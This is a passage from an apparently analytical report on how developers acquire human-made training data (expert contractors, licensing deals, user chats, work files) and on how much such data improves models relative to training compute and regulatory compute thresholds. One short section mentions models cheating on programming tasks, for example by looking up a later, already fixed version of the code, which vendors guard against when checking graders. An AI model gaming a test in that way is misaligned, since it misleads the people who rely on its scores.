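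The workforce is also international, though vendors do not publish a count by country. Handshake recruits graduates of more than 1,000 universities. Environment companies hire overseas developers to copy websites, and many people in Kenya, the Philippines and India still do cheaper labeling and checking. Spending is a poor measure of hours worked because the same budget buys many more hours in Manila than in New York.

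Experts do a growing share of data work. PYMNTS reports that they now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. It also reports that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs.

It is unclear how often these workers know which developer will use their work. Developers have reasons to hide it, since rivals could infer from a large order for legal tasks what a model was about to be trained on. Vendors may also know little about how a client uses their products. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used his company's environments for reinforcement learning and how much they used them to produce examples for models to imitate. Interviews with contractors could therefore show what kind of work developers were ordering, but seldom which model it had improved.

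### What payrolls and advertisements could tell an outsider

Job advertisements are public, and they name the fields that developers want. *Feeding the machine* mentions advertisements for nuclear engineers and animal trainers, and one vendor had a request for woodworking. If many advertisements for well-paid virology work suddenly appeared, a regulator would have good reason to ask vendors who was buying. But an advertisement seldom names the client, and a vendor may post one just to add people to its network. Mercor, for example, has signed up five million experts without having work for all of them.

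Payrolls are more informative because they record hours that someone paid for. A vendor's payroll could show how many hours lawyers worked on a project, and its invoices could show who bought the result. The expert-rich developer in the earlier example would be easy to find in these records. It spends $700 million a year, more than Mercor took in from all its customers in the first half of 2026, and spending that large would almost certainly appear in the records of several vendors. The fine-tuning team, which spends $5 million a year on data, would look like any other small customer.

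Developers can avoid vendors by doing the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. In-house teams save developers the vendor's margin and keep training priorities confidential. OpenAI already has a private platform, Feather, for its contractors and is building its own human data team. xAI has advertised for AI tutors since it started. Work moved in-house no longer appears in vendors' accounts, but it still appears in the developer's payroll. Job advertisements may even become more useful, because they carry the developer's name.

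### Why checking the work limits growth

Mercor has more than 160 registered experts for every one it pays on a given day, so it is not short of applicants, but checking their work is harder than recruiting them. A researcher at a small AI developer asked Barber and Denain how a company could be sure that its contractors were "not just using LLMs" to write the tasks. If they were, the buyer would be paying expert rates for tasks a model could have written.

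Someone has to check that each task can be solved, that the grader accepts good answers, and that a model cannot get a high score by cheating. A model can cheat on a programming task, for example, by looking up a later version of the code, where a person has already fixed the bug. Vendors find such flaws by letting models attempt the task, then correct the grader and try again, often many times.

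The size of the orders makes this harder. People in the industry told The Verge that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of scoring guides for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 guides would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work, not counting the time a second expert spends checking them. One founder said the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality was the only thing keeping his company's revenue from growing.

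A vendor's revenue measures how much work customers bought, not how much of it was good. Mercor doubled its annualized revenue in four months, but that doesn't mean it produced twice as much good work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments on the market were useless because their builders had used AI to produce buggy copies of websites. Fast growth may lower quality if new contractors arrive faster than a vendor can train people to review their work.

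Recruitment could still become a constraint. Palazzolo describes in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* how models are starting to surpass the experts who teach them. Once a model writes better contract memos than most lawyers, a vendor needs one of the remaining few to find its mistakes. The $400 advertisements may be an early sign of this, although a few high offers could also reflect competition for one urgent project. Good reviewers would probably become scarce before task writers did, because an ordinary lawyer who can no longer tell which of two excellent memos is wrong can still invent a realistic dispute.

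## Licensing deals and data collected from users, employees and firms

Developers also train on material that people made for other reasons, from newspaper archives to chats with customers. Developers pay to license archives, though the prices are often secret. Collecting chats may cost them nothing beyond running the service, and a record of data purchases would not include those chats.

### What archives cost

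Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, had logged 91 public AI content licensing deals by June 2026, according to *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), an update in his newsletter, Media & the Machine. News publishers were the sellers in 48 of them, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Kelly quotes a former Meta dealmaker who thinks there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Prices are usually undisclosed even for public deals. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) found a disclosed amount for only 16 of 73 deals.

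Most of the prices below come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. The terms of Meta's deal with News Corp come from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Roush (2026) in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*. The length of the HarperCollins license comes from Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Term | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million | 5 years | Access to archive and current news |
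| News Corp to Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least 3 years | Training on archives; showing new stories to users |
| Reddit to Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Not given | Search and training |
| New York Times to Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Not given | Summaries in Alexa; training |
| HarperCollins to Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 a title, half to the author | 3 years | Training, if the author agrees |
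| Shutterstock to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple, 2021–2024 | $25 million to $30 million per deal | Several years | Training on images and video |
| Freepik to unnamed AI firms, 2024 | About $6 million for 200 million images | Not given | Pre-training |
| SourceAudio to ElevenLabs and Music.AI, 2025 | $10 million | Several years | Training on songs |

Media & the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking* estimated that the first 34 deals were worth $816 million a year. That total must be partly guesswork, because so few sellers disclose a price. It is about an eighth to a sixth of what data vendors now take in, although developers have signed many more licenses since then.

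In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) calculates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. At that rate, a century of its journalism would supply 0.03 percent of them. Developers negotiate only with owners of large collections, because any single work adds almost nothing to a training corpus of this size. Sag argues that there are too few large collections to fill such a corpus.

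Specialist archives may matter more because the web has less material like theirs. Chegg, a homework-help company, earned $11 million from AI licensing in the first half of 2025 by selling questions with expert-written answers, which are already in the form of demonstrations. The health company Tempus licensed anonymized patient and genomic data for $200 million over three years.

### Training rights and display rights

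A license to train lets a developer use an article to adjust a model's parameters. A license to display lets a chatbot look up the article when a user asks a question, then quote or summarize it. This doesn't change the parameters, so the article affects only that answer.

News Corp sold Meta both rights. Keys (2026), in *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*, reports that CNN says Google will pay it for access to content to train AI. In November 2026, Anthropic bought live election polling data from the Associated Press, its first known payment to a news publisher. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, notes that the reported terms do not mention the agency's archive. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo became the first customer that month of a collective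 license that pays publishers based on how much an AI product uses their work and whether it credits them.

Licensing deals seem to be shifting toward display. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that, by Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while 40 to 50 percent now emphasize it. A deal can include training without emphasizing it, so the drop may be smaller than these figures suggest.

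Many contracts cover training and other uses for a single fee. The magazine publisher People Inc. calls its agreement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal" (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Jon Roberts, the company's innovation chief, says of such deals that "there's some amount of training encompassed in that" (Digiday, *People Inc.’s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*). Outsiders cannot tell how much of the fee pays for training. Some fees also help to end lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). Total spending on licenses could therefore keep rising even if developers stopped licensing text for training.

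Licenses seldom give one large developer data that its rivals cannot get. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark News Corp's deal with OpenAI as exclusive, but Meta licensed content from the same publisher less than two years later, so any exclusivity must have been narrow. Four large companies bought from Shutterstock. The developers without licensed data are mostly those that cannot afford it.

### Anthropic's books and the price of text

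In early 2024 Anthropic began buying printed books, slicing off their spines and scanning the pages. *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that the company bought tens of thousands at a time from dealers such as Better World Books, and sought a contractor to scan between 500,000 and two million in six months. Executives wanted Claude to learn "how to write well" rather than copy "low quality internet speak". Within about a year the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, according to the Washington Post report quoted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* (Price, 2026). That suggests a price of about $10 a book.

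Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books, and a group of authors sued. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that AI companies may train on books they have legally bought. He relied on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, but his ruling did not protect the pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts this at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed the approval.

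In the settlement, Anthropic paid $3,000 a book for having used a pirate library. The settlement isn't a license, so that figure isn't the price of the right to train on a book. The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying but kept any claims over its models' output and over anything the company did from August 25, 2025 onward. Under Alsup's ruling, the lawful price of training on a book is the price of a secondhand copy plus the cost of scanning it.

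If a book runs to 100,000 tokens, then 10 trillion tokens, roughly the minimum Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 5's pre-training text, would fill 100 million books. That much text would cost $500 billion at HarperCollins's rate, $300 billion at the settlement's rate and $1 billion at the scanning price.

Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, and authors have similar cases pending against Meta, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. If those courts required licenses, developers might spend far more on text without making any model more capable. A regulator that tracked data spending would have to distinguish higher spending caused by such rulings from spending on better data.

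### Chats and coding sessions

The operator of a popular chatbot receives a steady supply of requests, drafts and corrections from its users. Programming tools collect even more useful data, because a session contains a real task and often a sign of success, such as code that passes its tests or a change the user accepts. Barber and Denain note that Cursor and similar companies can turn this data into training tasks.

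The legal basis is usually the terms that users accept when they sign up. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an implicit exchange in which the company provides a free or subsidized service in return for rights to the data. Jia and colleagues report that Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta have been changing their terms, although the US Federal Trade Commission has warned that such changes may be deceptive.

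A platform can also sell what its users wrote. Jia and colleagues value Reddit's data licenses up to early 2024 at $203 million, none of which went to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Sag points out that Reddit does not own the copyright in those posts, so it is mainly selling reliable access to them.

Davies reports that Meta's Muse passed 10 million downloads in its first 40 days. As a rough calculation, suppose that 10 million people each write 200 tokens a day to an assistant and let its developer train on them. The developer would collect 730 billion tokens a year, or 2 billion a day, which is twice as many as in the earlier example's $100 million set of demonstrations.

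Most of those tokens would be worth very little. But if one user in a thousand corrected a draft each day, the developer would gain 3.65 million corrections a year without buying any. At $200 each, the bottom of the usual price range for a commissioned task, they would cost $730 million, slightly more than the expert-rich developer in the earlier example spends on data. A raw correction is worth less than a finished task because nobody has checked it or written a grader for it, but even at a tenth of that price, the corrections would be worth $73 million.

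Users can refuse if the developer gives them a choice, as Anthropic did for the Claude 4 models by using data only from people who had opted in. Large business customers can insist on stricter terms. In a comment on DePue's essay, a reader predicts that most big companies with valuable data will accept only "zero data retention", meaning that the developer keeps nothing, and that many would change suppliers if they suspected cheating. This is one person's forecast, but the motive is plausible, because a law firm whose drafts helped to train a public model would be giving its expertise to its competitors. Developers may therefore have the least user data on the kinds of professional work they most want.

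### Recordings and files from people's jobs

A recording of a lawyer's screen would show how she found a notice clause and which drafts she threw away, which her finished memo does not. Law in Action describes a class-action suit, filed in April 2026, which alleges that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers, shared the data with clients and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Any consent the contractors gave would be central to the case.

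An AI developer could also record its own staff, as far as their employment contracts and privacy law allow. Competitors could not buy the recordings, and the cost would be counted as ordinary wages. But the recordings would mostly show programming and AI research, because that is the work these companies hire people to do.

Developers have asked outsiders for work files to cover other professions. OpenAI and the data vendor Handshake asked contractors to upload documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code from current or past jobs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which draws on a report in Wired. Contractors had to pair each file with the request that prompted it, such as a manager's instruction. Each pair can serve as a demonstration, and its price need not cover the hours spent producing it. Outlook Business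 writes that OpenAI wanted the files for both training and evaluation, whereas Abdullahi (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, describes the purpose as testing models.

Mercor has approached professionals about buying their old work. Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the company asked visual effects artists for production files, including 3D scenes with camera and motion-tracking data. Mercor told the Journal that it "does not buy intellectual property", but some of its messages used the words "looking to purchase".

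The legal basis for these sales is weak. An employer or client usually owns such files, and confidentiality agreements often forbid sharing them. The contract lawyer from the earlier example may have dozens of real memos about suppliers, but she could seldom sell one lawfully. OpenAI gave its contractors a tool for removing private details, but removing them does not change who owns the file. The firm that owns it can refuse permission, though it may never learn that a former employee has sold a copy.

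### Software partners and acquisitions

Software companies know how people use their products and which cases are difficult. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling on biology workflows and to OpenAI's work with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. They think the software companies probably help create training tasks or environments, but the terms are private. The legal basis is a contract between the two firms, and a partner might accept a place in a popular chatbot instead of a fee.

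Other firms refuse access. Amazon, for example, has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. A developer could still pay someone to build an imitation of Amazon's store, but the copy would not include records of what real shoppers did.

A developer can get data that a company refuses to share by buying the company. DePue suggests that developers use their high valuations to acquire datasets or whole firms, and even run some companies at a loss for their data. He also suggests persuading important companies to stop deleting old records, even before any sale is agreed. A buyer would still have to keep the company's promises to its customers about their data.

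Meta's purchase of 49 percent of Scale AI for $14.3 billion is the largest deal that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list, although Scale's main asset is its ability to produce new data, not an archive. The price was more than twice the combined annual revenue of all data vendors. Because Meta bought shares, a tally of payments for data would exclude it.

### Where the cost would appear

These sources differ in how easily a rival could get the same data and in whether anyone would record a purchase.

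| Source | Could a rival get the same data? | Who can refuse? | Where the cost appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive licenses | Usually, for a fee | The publisher | License fees, often combined with display rights |
| Printed books | Yes | Hardly anyone, under Alsup's ruling | Book purchases and scanning |
| Users' sessions | Rarely | Users with a choice; business customers | Running the product |
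| Recordings of staff | No | Staff, where the law or their contracts allow | Wages |
| Past work files | Yes, if the seller or vendor sells them again | The employer or client that owns them | Payments to contractors and vendors |
| Software partnerships | Only if the partner agrees | The software company | Possibly nowhere |
| Acquired companies | No, unless the buyer sells access | The owners | Investments |

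Users' sessions are the hardest of these for a regulator to measure, because they can be both large and exclusive. Training on them would also add little to a compute count. The developer's model in the earlier example uses 100 billion parameters per token and has taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training it once on the whole year's 730 billion tokens would add about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 9.4 × 10^24, still under the European threshold. Training only on the useful corrections would add far less, though turning the sessions into training tasks could add much more.

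A research-spending trigger could also miss this stock of data. Ball's draft statute counts data acquisition as research, but the cost of running a public chatbot is mainly a product expense. Revenue would be a better guide here, unless most people use the service for free. The number of users would be better still, and a service with 10 million users is hard to hide. But user counts don't show whether a company trains on chats, so a regulator would also need to know how many users allow training and what the developer keeps from their sessions.

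## How much capability human-made data adds at the same training compute

A developer that buys legal memos or collects users' corrections gains an advantage only if training on them makes its models more capable. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, data often produced large gains in the field it covered and smaller gains elsewhere. Very few of these experiments compared expert work with a cheaper substitute.

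### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare improvements of different kinds, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert them into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement made by other means. A researcher tests a model trained with compute C, then tests a model that has the same compute plus the improvement. The researcher next estimates C′, the compute at which a model without the improvement would match the second score, and divides:

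compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP scores 60 percent on a test of contract law. If its training data also includes a collection of lawyers' memos, it scores 70 percent with the same compute. Models trained without the memos reach 70 percent only at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the memos raise the score as much as five times the compute would, a gain of 5. The developer still reports about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25, but on this test the model performs like one trained with twice the threshold.

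On a physics test the same memos might have a gain of 1, meaning no improvement. Davidson and colleagues' most extreme example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on people's demonstrations and on their preferences between answers. This extra training took about 0.3 percent of the original compute. The gain was more than 3,900 at following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but many tests showed no improvement, so InstructGPT was plainly not as capable overall as a model trained with 3,900 times the compute. These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and could often calculate only a minimum.

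### What the scaling formula leaves out

Researchers can estimate C′ because a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls fairly predictably as training grows. The best-known formula comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, and Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, restate it. With N for parameters and T for training tokens, as before, it is:

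loss = E + A / N^α + B / T^β

E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training text became. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and tokens. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to many training runs.

T counts tokens regardless of their quality. Quality affects the loss only through the constants, which hold only for the kind of text used to fit them. *It's All Training* (2026) points out that the original constants came from web text. The paper's small model, trained entirely on machine-made text, kept improving well past the usual guideline of 20 tokens per parameter. Better data might lower B, so that fewer tokens are enough, or raise β, so that the advantage grows with scale. The formula doesn't show which effect a new set of memos would have.

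Loss is also a poor way to compare data sets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that loss depends on the text the model has to predict. A model trained on repetitive spam, for example, can have a very low loss on more spam. Researchers therefore usually compare data sets by testing what the models trained on them can do.

### Better web text at the same compute

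The clearest experiment of this kind varied the text used for pre-training. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for newer model designs. The benefit of better text was much the same across designs.

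People wrote most of this text, but nobody commissioned it. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, a program picked pages from a far larger web crawl, favoring the kinds of page that had improved models in the past. The gain of 12 therefore came mainly from better selection of free material, so it is weak evidence about the value of paying lawyers.

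These runs also used only about a millionth of the compute set by the European threshold. The researchers suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. A developer that filtered very strictly would also have to train a large model on the same pages dozens of times, which tends to work worse than using more text of lower average quality.

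Gundlach and colleagues give a smaller figure for data, a factor of at most 3, which they call highly uncertain. They based it on other studies and ran no experiments on data themselves. The figure is part of their attempt to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for a factor of about 3,360, most of it from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The remaining factor of 6.5 is unexplained and may partly reflect better data. The estimates of 3 and 12 conflict less than they seem to, because the lower one describes ordinary web collections, which differ little from one another. The study behind it claimed a gain of 10 for its own newly filtered collection.

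Comparisons between released models are harder to interpret. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The two models were released five years apart, though, and developers changed their algorithms, filtering and use of machine-made data in that time.

### A thousand or two expert tasks

The experiments closest to the contract lawyer's work come from Surge AI and Mercor, which sell such work and benefit from good results. Each company improved an openly released model through reinforcement learning on experts' tasks and scoring guides.

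Mehta and colleagues, whose method for checking scoring guides is described earlier, trained a small model to follow long, complicated instructions. In a separate study at Surge AI, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained a much larger model in a simulated customer support department. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training on law, banking and consulting projects and testing on the public APEX-Agents benchmark.

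| Training set | Model | Expert tasks | Score on similar new tasks | Scores on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints | Qwen3-4B | About 900 | 57.9% to 73.4% | AdvancedIF, 28.2% to 36.6%; MultiChallenge, 41.1% to 51.2% |
| Corecraft | GLM 4.6 | 1,000 | 25.4% to 36.8% | Toolathlon, 18.8% to 25.6%; τ²-Bench Retail, 68.7% to 76.1% |
| Mercor's professional tasks | Qwen3.5-397B | 1,928 | 16.1% to 27.3% | Terminal-Bench 2.1, improved; GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, no clear change |

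In the top row, the first score is the share of statements in the scoring guides that the model satisfied. In the other two rows, it is the share of whole tasks that the model completed.

This training adds almost nothing to a compute count. GLM 4.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token and made 16 attempts at each of the 1,000 Corecraft tasks. Even if every attempt ran to 100,000 tokens, the total would be about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.004 percent of the European threshold. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, 1,928 such tasks would cost between about $400,000 and $3.9 million, which is within the budget of the hypothetical fine-tuning team described earlier.

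The gains carried over to some other kinds of work. Toolathlon includes jobs such as managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with customer support. Although Qwen3-4B was trained only on single requests, it improved most at remembering instructions over a long conversation, where its score rose from 23.6 to 45.7 percent. Mercor (2026) also reported that an earlier model trained on its tasks improved on three tests outside the training set. But Qwen3.5-397B got no better at the difficult science and general knowledge questions in GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Training on the tasks seems to have improved the models' ability to carry out long jobs more than their knowledge.

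None of these experiments shows how much of the gain depended on experts. Measuring that would require training the same model for equally long on public or machine-written tasks. Mehta and colleagues leave a comparison with synthetic tasks to future work. Mercor concludes that the data mattered more than the training algorithm, because the best algorithm change added 3.9 points and training as a whole added 10 to 12. But those 10 to 12 points include the effect of reinforcement learning, which might also have improved the model if it had trained on other tasks.

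Before any training, Mercor's team also fixed faults in the software the models used. One tool for slide presentations had returned nothing even when it succeeded. The fixes raised the average score of the smaller model in the study, Qwen3.6-35B, from 22.7 to 28.7 percent, about as much as one full pass through the training tasks would have. A before-and-after comparison that included such fixes would overstate how much the expert data helped.

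Two earlier runs with Mercor's tasks have a similar problem because they used different models. In *Expert data drives model performance*, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (January 2026) reported that training on 874 tasks nearly doubled GLM 4.6's score on APEX-Agents from 3.8 percent. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (February 2026) reported 26.6 percent on the corporate law portion after training on almost 2,000 tasks, but they used the newer GLM 4.7, so the difference doesn't show how much the extra thousand tasks helped.

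The most striking result in these studies is that, after training, Qwen3-4B came within half a point of a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size that had not had this training. The larger model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token, so if both models had read the same amount of text, it would have taken about 5.5 times as much compute to train, not 60 times. A gain of 5 or 6 times is still large for 900 tasks, but it comes from a single training run. The comparison may also favor the small model, which was a "thinking" version that reasons before it answers.

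### New ability or better use of old ability

Training can teach a model to do something new, or to do reliably what it could already do some of the time. Corecraft offers a way to tell these effects apart, because Mehta and colleagues ran GLM 4.6 on Toolathlon's 108 tasks three times before training and three times after.

| Toolathlon tasks solved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
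| In an average run | 20 | 28 |
| At least once in three runs | 32 | 38 |
| In all three runs | 10 | 19 |

The untrained model solved more tasks in three tries than the trained model solved in one, so much of the improvement was in reliability. The trained model also solved six more tasks at least once, but three tries are too few to show that the untrained model could not solve them. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a task would still fail all three tries 73 percent of the time.

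An example from Foody, Vidgen and Robinson also supports this. They asked a model whether a company's payments to its shareholders complied with American tax law, and gave it the company's records and a copy of the tax code. Before training, the model found the payment records but assumed that the payments matched each shareholder's stake, and it wrote a professional-looking memo with the wrong answer. After training, it read the relevant sections of the code, did the calculations and found that one shareholder had received too much. Training had made the model more likely to check the law, which it had been given both times.

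Mehta and colleagues relate such results to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which other researchers proposed in 2023 after fine-tuning a model, LIMA, on just 1,000 selected examples. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly everything it knows in pre-training, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to respond. If that is right, expert tasks bring out ability the model already gained in pre-training, and a compute threshold would still partly track how much those tasks can improve it. Even so, a regulator could not dismiss the improvement, because a model that succeeds every time at a dangerous task is a greater risk than one that succeeds occasionally.

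The comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 raises the same problem on a larger scale. o1 probably used less than 10 percent more compute than GPT-4o, but it scored 29 points higher on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI also reports that scores on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI and its co-authors think the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used the extra compute for pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

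Outsiders don't know how many of o1's training tasks experts wrote, so they can't tell how much of this gain came from human-made data. OpenAI also changed the training method, and o1's longer reasoning raises scores by itself.

### Comparisons with machine-made examples

A few recent experiments compare human-made and machine-made examples directly. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They estimated that a human-made pair cost $1.30 and a machine-made pair one or two cents. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, the machine-made pairs worked at least as well as the human-made ones.

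Equal budgets do not mean equal compute, however, because $1,000 bought 769 human-made pairs or about 98,000 machine-made ones for training in giving helpful answers. With 10,000 human-made pairs, costing $13,000, two of the three models did better than with any quantity of machine-made pairs. For those two models, the human data was better pair for pair, though far worse value for money. In summarizing, machine-made data stayed ahead throughout, and about 5,000 pairs, costing $100, provided most of its benefit.

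Training on small amounts of human data sometimes made models worse. Before one model was trained on human-made pairs, an AI judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 41 percent of the time. That fell to 20 percent after training on 230 pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. The study's human judgments came from crowd workers and Reddit users, among others, so the results may not apply to a senior lawyer's work.

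Two other studies found advantages for machine-made examples in more technical work. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that a model learned to use websites better from an AI system's demonstrations than from people's demonstrations of the same tasks. Its developers suspect this was partly because the human recordings were noisy, since people scroll by varying amounts. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on programming contest problems could do better with 25,000 real problems and 20,000 machine-written ones than with 81,000 real ones.

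Human-written scoring guides may be harder to replace. Mehta and colleagues cite a comparison in which model-written guides were about 27 percentage points less accurate.

### How well compute predicts capability

If some data sets have gains of 5 or more, training compute should be a poor guide to a model's capability. Whether it is depends on which models are compared. Mertens and colleagues studied the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Training compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores. The developer's identity explained another 14 percent, and 47 percent was specific to the individual model.

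Data quality could explain some of the difference in compute efficiency both between developers and between models from the same developer, as could distillation, engineering skill and luck. Even among models from the same large developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to perform equally well. On a mathematics test the factor was 186, perhaps because some developers had focused their training on mathematics.

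At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period they studied, used about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start. No difference in efficiency was nearly that large. But this result depends heavily on two models, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate. When the researchers repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute was still the main factor.

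Their data also provides little evidence about the methods that use the most expert tasks. They left out ten reasoning models, including o1. Adding these models made compute less important at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. The data also ends before the release of GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used less training compute.

When a compute threshold is used as a filter, the best model at a given level of compute matters more than the average one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates this ceiling from the strongest post-trained models. The ceiling rose consistently with compute, whereas models that had only been pre-trained often scored lower than others with less compute. Post-training, where most commissioned data is used, therefore seems to have made the relationship between compute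 and the best available performance more consistent.

The results of Mertens and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of what the expert tasks were worth. In their data, ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would take a score of 50 percent to 69. If the tests in the expert-task experiments responded to compute in the same way, these would be the gains:

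| Result | Approximate compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Mercor's tasks, on APEX-Agents | 7 |
| Corecraft tasks, on new Corecraft tasks | 5 |
| Corecraft tasks, on Toolathlon | 3 |
| Mercor's tasks, on GPQA | 1 |

These numbers could easily be off by a factor of several, because long office tasks may respond to compute quite differently from multiple-choice questions. As calculated earlier, a model just under the Californian threshold needed a gain of 5 to match the largest training run, and a model just under the European one needed a gain of 50. One or two thousand expert tasks might provide a gain of 5 within the field they cover. Nothing in these experiments comes near a gain of 50, although they used tiny amounts of data by the standards of a developer that spends $1 billion a year.

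### Two models below the European threshold

Mercor's experiment comes close to a direct test, because both of its models were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed about 98 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, more than six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Qwen3.6-35B uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed about 560 trillion, nearly twice DePue's estimate of all the useful text on the public internet.

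After training on the expert tasks, the smaller model beat Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model from late 2025, on APEX-Agents. The larger model reached 27.3 percent. When Vidgen and colleagues introduced the benchmark in January 2026, the best scores in its three professions ranged from 22.7 to 27.3 percent, mostly from versions of GPT-5. Within eight months, fewer than 2,000 expert tasks had helped a model below the threshold match the earlier frontier in the work those tasks covered.

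Frontier models had improved in the meantime. Mercor now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2 percent on APEX-Agents, though Mercor may have changed the test or the scoring since January. Gemini's lead over the two Qwen models is far larger than the 10 to 12 points they each gained from the expert tasks.

Compute may not explain all of this lead. Mercor sells the tasks used in the experiment off the shelf, and its customers include the largest developers. Google may have trained Gemini 4 on the same tasks or on many more like them, in which case the best-scoring model had the advantage in both compute and data.

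## Whether machine-made data can replace human work

Google would have less reason to buy Mercor's tasks if its own models could make equally good ones. Models already write a lot of training data. For simple work, their examples were often better value than people's in the comparisons described above. How far models can replace experts depends mostly on whether a computer can check the results.

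### Text from a stronger model

One model can write text for another to learn from. According to Epoch AI, much of the text Microsoft used to train phi-4, which it released in 2024, came from a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models can also improve existing text, for example by expanding a short mathematics problem into a solution that shows every step.

In distillation, a student model can learn from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to possible next words, as well as from the text the teacher writes. After "the client must first give written", a teacher might put a 90 percent probability on "notice" and 6 percent on "warning". A student that learns to match these probabilities gets more information from each token than one that sees only "notice". A developer can easily do this with its own models, as Meta did when it used its largest Llama 4 model to train two smaller ones. A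 company that can only buy a rival's answers usually has to train on the text alone.

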